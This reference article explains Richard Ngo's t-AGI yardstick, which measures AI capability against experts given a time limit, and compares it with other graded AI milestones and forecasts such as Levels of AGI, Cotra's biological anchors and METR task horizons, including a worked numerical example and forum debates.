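# t-AGI and other graded AI milestones defined by comparison with time-limited human experts

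## AI milestones as thresholds and as graded scales

t-AGI is a proposed yardstick for progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The AI researcher Richard Ngo put it forward in 2023 as an alternative to asking whether a system is or is not an "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine with roughly the all-round mental ability of a person. Ngo compares the system with human experts who have a limited time for each task. A system that beats most experts when they have one minute ranks low on his scale, and one that beats most experts when they have a year ranks very high.

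t-AGI is one of many proposed AI milestones. A milestone is a capability or event specified in advance, so that forecasters can predict when it will happen and observers can judge whether it has. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman says milestones can be used to gauge how close AI is to having real effects in the world and to focus researchers on a hard problem, as prize competitions do. Forecasting depends on the first use. AI companies often announce new systems, and a test fixed beforehand helps show which of them are genuine advances.

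Many milestones rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that is the same for every system. A score of 70% means little until one knows how people do on the same tasks, so researchers record human attempts. Each recorded attempt is a human baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. An expert is a person with training and practice in the task's field, and the test's designer must decide how much training is enough.

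### Why "AGI" serves badly as a threshold

The term "artificial general intelligence" has had more than one meaning almost from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in place of human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book that took Legg's term as its title emphasized self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems.

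Later definitions of AGI vary more widely. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, collected some of them in a 2026 essay. OpenAI has defined AGI both as systems generally smarter than humans and as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, defines it as a system that efficiently picks up skills outside its training data. Google DeepMind requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A system that did most office work superbly but learned new skills slowly could be AGI under OpenAI's second definition but not under Chollet's.

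Having several definitions of AGI did little harm for a long time, but it matters now because AI capabilities are "jagged", meaning that the same system can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. The definitions may therefore be met years apart, whereas they would all have been met at about the same time if machine ability had risen evenly from mouse to chimpanzee to human. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. A forecaster who averages AGI dates from both groups is combining predictions of different events.

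Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that better wording would help. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus and hides disagreement rooted in conflicting values about what AI research is for. They list eight senses of "generality" alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to be trained for any task, and its performance on new kinds of data. They recommend pursuing multiple specific goals instead. Their criticism still partly applies to graded scales, because someone has to choose what the scale measures.

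Even with an agreed definition, a yes-or-no threshold would measure progress poorly, because every system that falls short gets the same result, however much it improves on the one before. People who plan for advanced AI may care more about the order in which intermediate abilities arrive, and how far apart, than about the date of the final one. A spectrum measure, a milestone whose result is a continuous quantity rather than a pass or a fail, can show how each new system compares with earlier ones. It can still behave like a threshold if systems go from the bottom of the scale to the top within a release or two.

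### What makes a milestone good

Newman sets four conditions. A milestone should be:

- clearly defined, unambiguous and straightforward to evaluate;
- a sign of real impact on the economy and society;
- directly about the question of interest, with no easier question put in its place;
- proof against degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording and miss the point.

A proxy is an easier question used in place of the real one, and AI researchers have often relied on proxies. Early researchers wanted to know whether a computer could reason. That was hard to evaluate, so they asked whether it could play good chess, which seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score. But a program that searches through possible moves and judges positions by rules of thumb can play excellent chess and do nothing else. The bar exam is a similarly flawed test of whether AI could practise law. GPT-4, OpenAI's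 leading model of 2023, passed it. Newman attributes the pass to a vast amount of memorised training material and points out that the model lacked other things a lawyer needs, such as a working memory of the case, reliable extended reasoning and the habit of sticking to known facts.

Bar exams work tolerably well for people because the relevant human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can answer the questions can usually also remember a client's instructions from last week. An AI system's abilities may not be correlated in the same way, so even a carefully designed proxy that works well for humans can fail for machines. The features that make a proxy attractive also let a system pass it by a shortcut. In an exam, unlike in real legal work, the booklet contains everything needed to answer the questions, and the answers are easy to mark consistently.

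This partly explains why AI milestones so often disappoint when they are reached. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, an earlier essay, Newman remarked that people regularly declare a feat far off shortly before AI achieves it. In the later essay, he says that everyone then sees how the program works, decides that the feat never required intelligence, and proposes a new test. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, has followed this pattern. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), drawing on an article in *Scientific American*, noted that GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025 and that the news drew little attention. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but if Newman is right about proxies, the original tests were poor measures of intelligence.

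He recommends real-world tasks with economic stakes, and cites self-driving cars as evidence, since progress on them repeatedly fell short of expectations during the years when progress on chess and exams repeatedly exceeded them. A single example is weak evidence for a general rule.

Threshold milestones can also be met by degenerate solutions. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, contains 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations by a program called Racter. On a literal reading, the milestone "first published book of fiction by an AI" was therefore reached four decades ago. But Racter was a simple piece of special-purpose software, and the book attracted readers only because a computer had written it. *Beyond the Turing Test*, also by Newman, gives an even older example. From 1965 onwards, a very simple program called ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist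 with stock replies, misled some people who did not know they were typing to a machine. Any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" is open to flukes like these. A high percentage over many tasks is harder to achieve by a fluke, which is another point in favour of spectrum measures.

Newman prefers real-world tasks, but measuring progress on them has its own problem, which he calls self-pollution. One of his candidate measures is the percentage of open issues (publicly listed requests for fixes and improvements) that an AI can resolve across open-source software projects. Suppose a new system can resolve 400 of a project's 1,000 open issues. Once users have run it and closed those 400, the same system scores zero on the 600 that remain. The measure will stay near zero however capable AI becomes, because the remaining issues are always those AI cannot yet resolve. Counting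 the closed issues that AI resolved without help avoids this, but that count reflects the combined effect of all the tools in use, with a delay, and cannot rate a particular new system. Newman admits that he has no good fix. He thought only two milestones on his list met every condition: top marks in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and a robot that can do the laundry in a house it has never seen. Even this short list seems slightly generous, since the Putnam is an exam rather than a real-world task.

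An earlier, more technical version of Newman's essay also considered two spectrum measures that others had proposed, t-AGI and the share of economic activity that AI can perform. Newman judged that both avoid the usual drawbacks of graded measures: dependence on artificial tests, abrupt jumps, and the danger that a convenient benchmark speeds up the progress it is meant to track. But he found both difficult to evaluate in practice, which is a serious problem because ease of evaluation is part of his first condition. The difficulty also means that anyone who wants a number soon will measure an easier proxy instead.

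### What other graded scales vary

Several research groups have proposed graded scales that measure different things. "Levels of AGI", published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a grid that rates performance and breadth separately, whereas the term AGI combines them. Its performance levels, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), run from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, superhuman, where a system outperforms every human. Level 4, "Virtuoso", requires at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The grid classes the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems, and as of 2024 it listed no general system at that level.

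*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a single score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains, which count for 10% each, are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The domain scores are more informative than these totals. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues state explicitly that they measure cognitive abilities and do not predict automation.

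Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, though not the same ten. Theirs include attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. A large sample of people would take the same tests as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The system's profile would then show what percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty. The method is still a plan, and the profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. They also find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

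A percentile also depends on who is in the sample. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues refer to skilled adults. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults in legal reasoning might be unremarkable among lawyers.

AI progress can also be measured by share of economic activity, which uses paid work instead of test items. This can mean the share AI could perform or the share it does perform, and the second lags behind the first because firms and regulators take time to adapt. Measurers see Newman's self-pollution problem as a reason to fix the list of jobs at some past year, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to track prices. Toner questions economic measures in general, saying that some of the people who have thought hardest about the matter expect that AI could transform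 the world without a dramatic change in economic statistics.

The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* argues that attempts to combine benchmarks try to extract more information than the benchmarks contain, and recommends tracking key milestones or zones of capability directly instead. Newman has since complained in forum comments that much discussion treats capability as a one-dimensional quantity whose growth can be projected forward. The objection applies to the single score of Hendrycks and colleagues, because "57%" does not show that one domain scored zero. It also applies to t-AGI, which has to reduce performance on "most cognitive tasks" to one value of t.

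| Scale | What varies along it | Human reference | Where time enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Percentile, and breadth | Skilled adults | On neither axis |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score over ten domains | A well-educated adult | The system's speed on simple tasks is one domain |
| Burnell and colleagues | Percentile on each of ten faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | The system's response speed, outside the ten faculties |
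| Share of economic activity | Fraction of paid work | The workforce | Not directly |
| t-AGI | Time allowed to the human | Most experts | It is the axis |

Ngo's t is the time given to the human expert, whereas the other scales that deal with time explicitly measure how long the AI takes. Hendrycks and colleagues base a tenth of their score on reaction times, reading speed and similar measures. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their taxonomy because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours.

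Every human baseline has a time limit, whether or not it is stated. On the same question, an AI system might write a better memo than a lawyer who has five minutes and a much worse one than a lawyer who has a week. Exams and chess tournaments set a time limit but leave it out of the result, while Ngo uses the limit itself as the measure. Time has the same units in law as in biology, and one limit can be twice as long as another. In contrast, nobody can say whether the step from Virtuoso to superhuman is larger or smaller than the step before it.

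Newman's list applies a similar idea to software, based on whether an AI can independently complete a project that takes a skilled programmer a given number of hours. He imagines the scale running from one hour to eight hours to a month, and he excludes work that is long only because it consists of many unrelated details, such as correcting every spelling mistake in the comments of a large program. Placing projects on the scale would require timing people on them, and he points out that each data point for a one-month project requires a person-month of work.

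## What the definition of t-AGI says

Newman's scale sorts software projects by how long they take a programmer. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, instead limits the experts' time. He defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms "most human experts who are given time t" on most cognitive tasks. Anyone testing a system against that definition has to make a decision about each part, and Ngo makes only some of those decisions in his short forum post.

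### The definition, part by part

The phrase "most cognitive tasks" sets how broad the system's abilities must be. "Cognitive" leaves out manual work, although one of Ngo's examples, running scientific experiments, often involves some. "Most" presumably means more than half, but Ngo gives only examples, not a full list of tasks to count. A reader of the post suggested having a language model generate task descriptions under a fixed protocol. Two testers could then get the same tasks, but the tasks would reflect what the model tends to write about.

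"Beats" requires a better result than the expert's, so an AI's result can be acceptable and still fall short. In a discussion of the post with readers, Ngo agreed that AI would soon summarise books passably. But he expected it to take significantly longer to beat the summary that a median expert could write in a month, because that expert would explore how the book's ideas connect.

Ngo compares systems with "most human experts" rather than laypeople because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. Few people play serious chess or write programs, so "better than most humans" at either has no clear meaning. He sets no exact bar for who counts as an expert and doubts that the choice will make much difference. One reader asked whether a system had to reach the 99th percentile or the 50th, and another replied that the wording seems to put both uses of "most" at 50%. Ngo's mention of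 a median expert fits that reply.

"Given time t" limits the time spent on the task, but not the expert's earlier years of training. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that the physicist Edward Witten can answer in one second many questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of 2023, because he has built up intuitions over many years. Byrnes suggested a further condition, that the human should start out knowing only things that appear many times on the internet. Ngo answered that most human knowledge is on the internet anyway, so only cherry-picked questions would show such a gap. He also argued that the learning is itself a task, so a month of original research on a new laser sensor is a one-month task, and quizzing the researcher about that sensor afterwards is not a fair one-second task. This reply answers the objection only by adding a rule about which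 tasks count that is not in the definition.

Ngo also doesn't specify whether a "day" means a working day. In a comment, he counted a day as 10,000 seconds, which is closer to eight hours (28,800 seconds) than to twenty-four (86,400). A month contains about 170 working hours or about 730 calendar hours, so the choice changes t by a factor of more than four.

### The definition as a formula

Ngo wrote no formula. The one below is this reference's own, and it sets both uses of "most" at one half. Let D be a distribution over cognitive tasks, that is, a list of tasks with a weight for each. For a task x, let E(x) be the population of experts in it. Let q(S, x) be the quality of the system S's result, and let q(e, x, t) be the quality of what expert e achieves in time t. Then:

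w(x, t) = the share of experts e in E(x) for whom q(S, x) > q(e, x, t)

S is a t-AGI if the tasks with w(x, t) > ½ make up more than ½ of D.

The definition requires a majority of experts on a majority of tasks, so its result can differ sharply from a simple count of wins. A system qualifies if it beats just over half of the experts on just over half of the tasks, even if it beats nobody on the rest and so wins only about a quarter of all individual contests. A system can also win three quarters of the contests without qualifying, if it beats every expert on exactly half of the tasks and exactly half of the experts on the other half.

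The outcome can also depend on the weights in D. Answering messages will count for more than designing drugs if the weights reflect how often people do each task, but designing drugs may well count for more if they reflect pay per hour.

### The ladder from one second to one year

Ngo illustrates the scale with six values of t.

| t | Tasks at which the system would have to beat experts |
|---|---|
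| 1 second | Trivia; naming the objects in a picture; spotting an ungrammatical sentence; guessing what happens when someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video; common-sense reasoning; looking up a fact; blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Exams; short articles; most white-collar tasks, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion; therapy; the rules of a new game |
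| 1 day | Insightful essays; business negotiations; building an app; reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup; supervising a large project; writing an operating system; making a new scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

He expects longer time limits to be harder for AI mainly because staying coherent over a long stretch of work is difficult. The economic effects would begin well below the longest time limits, since he places most tasks in white-collar jobs at the one-hour level.

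Ngo stops at a year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be split into subtasks that people can do without understanding the whole. On his account, this applies even to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took far longer than a year. One reader objected that becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes more than a year. The reader argued that a system that could do every existing job but could not learn new ones would still leave work for people. Finding the right subtasks may also be the hardest part of a long project, and a worker who can do every subtask may not be able to work out what the subtasks should be.

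The decomposition argument also raises a problem for shorter time limits. *AI Safety 101* (2024), an online introduction, asks whether enough 1-second AGIs working together could do one-minute tasks, and so count as a 1-minute AGI. If every task could be split up this way, all the levels of t-AGI would be equivalent. Ngo therefore needs decomposition to work for tasks longer than a year and mostly fail for shorter ones. That is plausible, since a year is long enough to absorb a lot of context, but he offers it as an intuition.

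### The system's own time and computing power

The formula doesn't include how long the system takes. Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies of an AI run and for how long. He suggests that a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that the system needs. In most cases, he expects the main obstacle to be doing the task at all, and he expects a system that can do it to almost always need only a negligible fraction. In the exchange with Byrnes, he said theframework is meant to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded time.

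A t-AGI may therefore be slower and more expensive than the experts it beats. It could make a thousand attempts at a problem over a week and submit the best one. A reader proposed a longer label, (t,n)/(w,h), where n is the number of humans, w is the system's power consumption in watts and h is its running time. The extra terms would be more useful to an employer, who cares what the work costs, than to a forecaster who wants to know whether any machine can do it.

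### Two readings of t

The definition and the ladder do not quite match. In the definition, the tasks are the same for every t and only the experts' time limit changes, so an 8-hour test gives the same experts more time than a 1-hour test. This is the budget reading (the name is not Ngo's). On the ladder, the tasks themselves change, from trivia at one second to operating systems at one month. This suggests the length reading, on which an 8-hour AGI beats experts at tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours. Ngo uses both readings, and at one point writes of tasks that "only take time t".

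The budget reading partly explains the ladder. An expert who has one second to write an operating system produces nothing, so any system that produces a few working lines wins. The expert can compete only on tasks that a person can do in a second, and those are the tasks on Ngo's bottom rung. But the easy wins still count towards "most". If most of D consists of tasks that take hours, a mediocre system that produces something for each of them is a 1-second AGI, even if it is bad at naming objects in pictures. Ngo can hardly have meant that. The length reading avoids the problem because it excludes long tasks from the test when t is short.

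A different advantage of the budget reading is that a t-AGI is automatically an s-AGI for every shorter time s. An expert with eight hours can do at least as well as the same expert with one hour, because the expert can stop early. The system's result does not depend on the experts' limit. So on each task the system beats at least as many experts when they have one hour as when they have eight, and it wins every task at one hour that it wins at eight. Each system therefore has a single highest t and qualifies at every shorter time.

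The argument fails on the length reading, because the one-hour tasks and the eight-hour tasks are different tasks. A system might beat experts at most month-long projects but lose to them at most snap judgements, which would make it a 1-month AGI but not a 1-second AGI. The definition allows this, though how often real systems behave this way is an empirical question.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated forecasts with Ngo under the post, gave his numbers for AGIs that can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks of a given length "or less". Under this wording, unlike Ngo's, a system that qualifies at one length also qualifies at every shorter length. This depends on the word "all" as well as "or less". With "most" instead, a system could qualify at one month by succeeding at most tasks lasting up to a month, yet fail at most of those that last a second.

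### A worked example

Suppose a tester picks five tasks, finds three experts for each, and scores every result from 0 to 100. All the numbers in this example are invented. The system has one score per task because only the experts have a time limit.

| Task | System | Experts after 1 hour | Experts after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a short story | 80 | 50, 60, 70 | 70, 75, 85 |
| Summarise a book | 70 | 20, 30, 40 | 65, 75, 80 |
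| Draft a contract | 65 | 45, 60, 70 | 60, 80, 85 |
| Repair a faulty program | 50 | 40, 55, 60 | 70, 85, 90 |
| Design an experiment | 40 | 35, 45, 50 | 60, 70, 80 |

When the experts have one hour, the system beats all three on the translation and the summary, two of three on the contract, and only one of three on the program and the experiment. It beats most of the experts on three of the five tasks, so it is a 1-hour AGI. When the experts have eight hours, it still beats two of the three translators but loses to most of the experts on the other four tasks, so it is not an 8-hour AGI.

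Now suppose the tester replaces the program and the experiment with a technical manual to translate and a quiz of 500 general-knowledge questions. On the manual, the system scores 85, and the experts score 70, 80 and 90 after eight hours. On the quiz, the system scores 95, and the experts score 60, 65 and 70. The system now wins three of the five tasks at eight hours and counts as an 8-hour AGI, although the system itself has not changed. If the tester had instead replaced only the short story in the original set with a second experiment like the first, the system would have won just two tasks at one hour and would not have counted even as a 1-hour AGI.

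On the budget reading, t can also be understood through each task's catch-up time, the shortest time in which at least half of the experts match or beat the system. In the original table, the catch-up time is more than eight hours for the short story, between one and eight hours for the summary and the contract, and under an hour for the other two tasks. A system is a t-AGI when more than half of its catch-up times are longer than t. Its place on the scale is therefore essentially the median catch-up time, and swapping tasks matters so much because it moves that median.

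One reader asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The median catch-up time gives a single grade but hides how much the times vary across tasks. A system whose catch-up times are all near three hours can get the same grade as one that people overtake within a minute on some tasks and never on others.

*AI Safety 101* quotes an estimate that resembles a catch-up time. The estimate is a guess, based on informal early experiments, that people needed about three minutes per problem to be as useful overall as GPT-4 as a source of trusted, high-quality labour. This figure covers only one kind of work, and grading GPT-4 as a t-AGI would have required such figures for a fair sample of all cognitive tasks.

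### Groups of people and superintelligence

Ngo predicts that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. He expects comparisons with single experts to become uninformative at some point, so he adds a second number to describe performance beyond that. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on tasks for time t.

The extended scale does not reduce to the original one when n is 1, because a t-AGI has to beat most experts, while a (t,n)-AGI has to beat any group of n experts. Groups of one include the best person alive at each task, so a (1 hour, 1)-AGI must beat that person, whereas a 1-hour AGI need only beat the median expert.

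The second number also means that systems can no longer be ranked in a single order. One person working for a thousand hours puts in the same total effort as a thousand people working for one hour, but the single person can write a coherent novel, while the group can draw on a far wider range of specialist knowledge. One system might beat only the single person and another might beat only the group, and neither system would be more capable overall.

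Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outperforms all of humanity working together for a year. As a reader pointed out, 8 billion people cannot in practice collaborate on one task for a year, so it is unclear how anyone could measure this. More money would not solve the problem, because the result would depend on how well humanity organised itself, which a tester would have to imagine. A disorganised humanity would be much easier to beat than one that sent each problem to the hundred people best suited to it.

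Unsolved problems offer some indirect evidence. A system that proves a theorem several hundred mathematicians have sought for decades has outperformed a large, real group with a long time limit. But that is only one task, and such problems are famous because people have failed to solve them, so the sample is biased in the machine's favour.

### How later writers have used the scheme

Several teaching texts on AI safety have repeated Ngo's scheme, usually with changes. The first version of *AI Safety 101* (2023) gives the human expert and the AI the same time limit, so an AI that does better than the expert when each has one second is a one-second AGI. The 2024 version and *What is the t-AGI framework?* (2025), an explainer from the website AISafety.info, also use equal limits.

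Equal limits remove the ordering that the budget reading provides. Under Ngo's rule, a system that needs ten minutes to produce an excellent answer to anything beats experts who have an hour and experts who have a minute. Under equal limits, it can still be a 1-hour AGI, but it is not a 1-minute AGI, because after one minute it has produced nothing. The revised scale measures speed as well as ability, so faster hardware alone could raise a system's grade at short limits.

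There are also two smaller changes. The 2023 text and the AISafety.info explainer both describe superintelligence as an AGI that "takes one year to outperform" all 8 billion humans, so the year becomes the time the AGI works instead of the time limit on the humans. The explainer also defines an expert as anyone capable of doing the tasks. This is a far lower bar than the word usually suggests, and it makes "most experts" easier to beat on tasks where merely capable people do worse than specialists.

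Grey and Segerie (2024) use a different scale in *Capabilities*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*. Their section on *Intelligence* follows the "Levels of AGI" grid and expresses both axes as percentages. They estimate, for example, that GPT-4 outperformed roughly half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of cognitive tasks. Ngo's sentence fixes both quantities with the word "most", while Grey and Segerie let them vary and leave out the human time limit. They ask how to treat systems that exceed human performance "only for short durations", but their grid has no axis for duration.

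The AISafety.info explainer rates the systems of mid-2025 as 1-minute AGI and close to 1-hour AGI, whereas Ngo had judged those of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs. It says that moving from a t-AGI to a 2t-AGI takes seven months, a figure taken from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Going from one minute to one hour takes about six doublings, or roughly three and a half years at that rate, which fits the explainer's remark that 1-hour AGI was a few years off. But METR's figure describes how quickly the length of the tasks that AI completes has grown, so using it as the growth rate of t assumes the length reading and that completing a task amounts to beating most experts at it.

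## Whether task length orders what is hard for AI

On the length reading, a single value of t is informative only if tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI. If translation were easy for AI systems and mechanical design hard, regardless of the length of the job, a system's grade would mostly reflect how many translations the tester had included. The budget reading orders the grades by definition, but a forecaster who wants to know which tasks a 1-day AGI can do must still assume that longer tasks are generally harder for AI.

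### Ngo's reasons for expecting long tasks to be harder

Ngo calls the value of his framework an empirical matter, and *Clarifying and predicting AGI* gives his reasons only briefly. The main one is that staying coherent over time is very difficult. Humans still struggle with it even though Ngo assumes that evolution selected strongly for it, so the ability is probably hard to build. One reader doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another answered that they had to plan months ahead where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children. A further reply was that this differs from an expert's planning, which depends on abstract thought and has been under selection for only about 50,000 years. If that is right, people may be bad at long projects because there has been little selection for the ability, and their difficulty is weak evidence of how hard such projects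 will be for machines.

Ngo's other reasons are specific to machines. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. It also reads its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which models received all the knowledge and plans they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. In models that answer without reasoning first, earlier errors still raised the error rate at later steps. But when Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. Drift therefore seems to be a real problem that better training can reduce. Ngo expected the same of the weaknesses in 2023 model designs, and put little weight on them.

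He also argues that training on longer tasks takes more computing power and more real time. A system trained on one-minute tasks can get feedback 1,440 times a day, while one trained on month-long tasks gets it once a month. Developers can run many copies in parallel, but each copy still takes a month. Real time is less of a constraint when a computer can run the whole task faster than a person could. A model might do years' worth of reasoning about a theorem in a few hours, but a startup's customers would still take just as long to make decisions.

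Ngo expects almost all projects longer than a year to split into shorter pieces, so difficulty should rise with task length up to about a year and then level off.

### Horizon length in Cotra's forecast

Ngo's claim about computing power draws on a well-known forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth. Her formula is:

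training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, a second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and K and α are constants estimated from past training runs. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model improved it. The term in brackets is the number of horizons the model needs to learn from.

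Doubling H doubles the compute needed for training. Cotra considered every value from one subjective second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute needed to train a model about as computationally powerful as the brain ranged from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H. She also considered a smaller model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. With an H of one hour, 10^11 operations per second and 3 billion parameters, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, which she estimated would cost $200 million.

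Horizon length differs from task length, and a long task can have a short horizon. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra expected its horizon to be much shorter because the model mostly has to learn fluent English, which can be judged from a few words. A game of Dota 2, an online battle game, takes about 20 minutes. OpenAI's system learned to play it well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, mainly because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

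Cotra suggests that a problem's overall horizon may be an average of the horizons of the skills it involves. Suppose a system must learn 10,000 units, of which 9,999 have a horizon of one step and one has a horizon of 10,000 steps. The average is about two steps, even though success depends on a decision whose result appears 10,000 steps later. She offers this as a toy example and is unsure how well it represents real training.

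A short task can also have a long horizon if the model must acquire the ability to learn. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs. Cotra thought that a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so she took horizons of that length as a naive starting point.

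She also listed ways to avoid such long horizons. People can reward actions that they know will pay off later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train models on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. In the discussion under Ngo's post, Daniel Kokotajlo expected that training mostly on short tasks, with a little on long ones, would be enough. He estimated that training transformative AI would take about 10^29 operations, compared with the roughly 10^36 that he attributed to Cotra and others. If he is right, long tasks may become feasible soon after short ones, so t may grow quickly.

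Higher training costs also delay AI's ability to do long tasks by less if developers' resources grow quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the forecast, reports that Cotra underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

### Skills that take years to learn and a second to use

Some of the work behind a task may happen before the clock starts. Byrnes gave the example of Witten, whose instant answers on string theory rest on years of study. He also pointed out that a chess grandmaster with one second per move could crush GPT-4, or any other AI not trained extensively on chess. In another example, he described helping to design an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he could immediately list the good and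 bad effects of a proposal to lower the laser's peak power, even if nobody had raised that question before.

Byrnes thought the important ability was the one he used during the month or two of learning, when he built up concepts for a device with no close counterpart on the internet. He doubted that a language model could make up for lacking this ability by reading notes while it worked. He argued that knowledge built into a model by training can do things that knowledge in its context window cannot, and that no text in the window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

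Ngo responded by counting the learning as part of the task and calling such questions cherry-picked. Byrnes then suggested asking Witten to pose a question that he could answer but no AI could. Ngo replied that an AI could equally pose a mathematical problem that no human could solve in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, because if GPT-4 could not answer a question in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in a thousand years either. But Ngo's framework limits only the human's time.

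Ngo's rule settles who wins a one-second contest, but Byrnes was asking what a person can learn that a machine never will. If the month of learning counts as part of the task, the lidar example fits the claim that longer tasks are harder. But task length then depends on who is doing the task, since Byrnes needs a second to answer a question that might take a newcomer weeks. Chess fits the claim less well, because a grandmaster's years of practice are not part of any one move. Either the move is a one-second task that was very hard for GPT-4, or the practice counts and every skilled judgement becomes a task lasting years.

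Byrnes preferred to measure a task by how many months it would take to train a smart recent graduate to do it, a test adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. For language models, he would replace the graduate with someone who had read the entire internet. Ngo objected that an untrained graduate could finish a long video game, summarise a book or spend a month planning an event, none of which AI could do in 2023. All three tasks are easy by Newport's test, which measures only the specialist training needed, but hard on Ngo's scale, which measures only the time taken.

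Learning a whole profession is a harder case for Ngo, because it takes more than a year and his scale stops at one year. Splitting a surgeon's training among ten people would not produce a surgeon, even though the training comes in courses and rotations, because one person needs all of the knowledge while operating. Ngo's argument about long projects relies on subtasks that people can do without the full context, and learning a profession largely consists of acquiring that context. He could reply that an AI learns existing professions during training, before anyone gives it a task, but there would be no training data for professions that do not exist yet. A 1-year AGI in Ngo's sense could therefore still be unable to learn a newly created profession, which people regularly do.

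### Equal lengths and unequal difficulty

Byrnes also compared two month-long tasks that seemed to him very different in difficulty for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but he thought AI would manage it soon, if it could not already. A month of original lidar research, he said, was "forever beyond" large language models without new algorithmic breakthroughs. On his account, the difficulty depends on what the person does during the month. Following a long plot is easy for AI, partly because it can work on many parts of the book at once, but building new concepts on top of one another is hard.

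Ngo pointed out that a passable summary falls well short of an expert's, which narrows the gap between Byrnes's two tasks. In the same exchange, he accepted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he still expected it to master them closer together in time than one would otherwise predict. This weaker claim allows exceptions, so Byrnes's pair of tasks cannot refute it. It would be wrong if tasks of the same length differed so much in difficulty that their length hardly helped predict success.

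A system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others poses a similar problem. Its single grade is useful only if the unevenness follows a pattern. If longer tasks are harder within each field but the system is further along in some fields than in others, testers can report a separate t for each field, such as law or programming. This would not help if length does not predict difficulty even within a field.

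Software provides the most evidence on this question. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR had timed skilled engineers on most of these tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian compared the human times with their own estimates of how difficult each task was for AI. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, and each doubling of human time increased difficulty by roughly the same amount.

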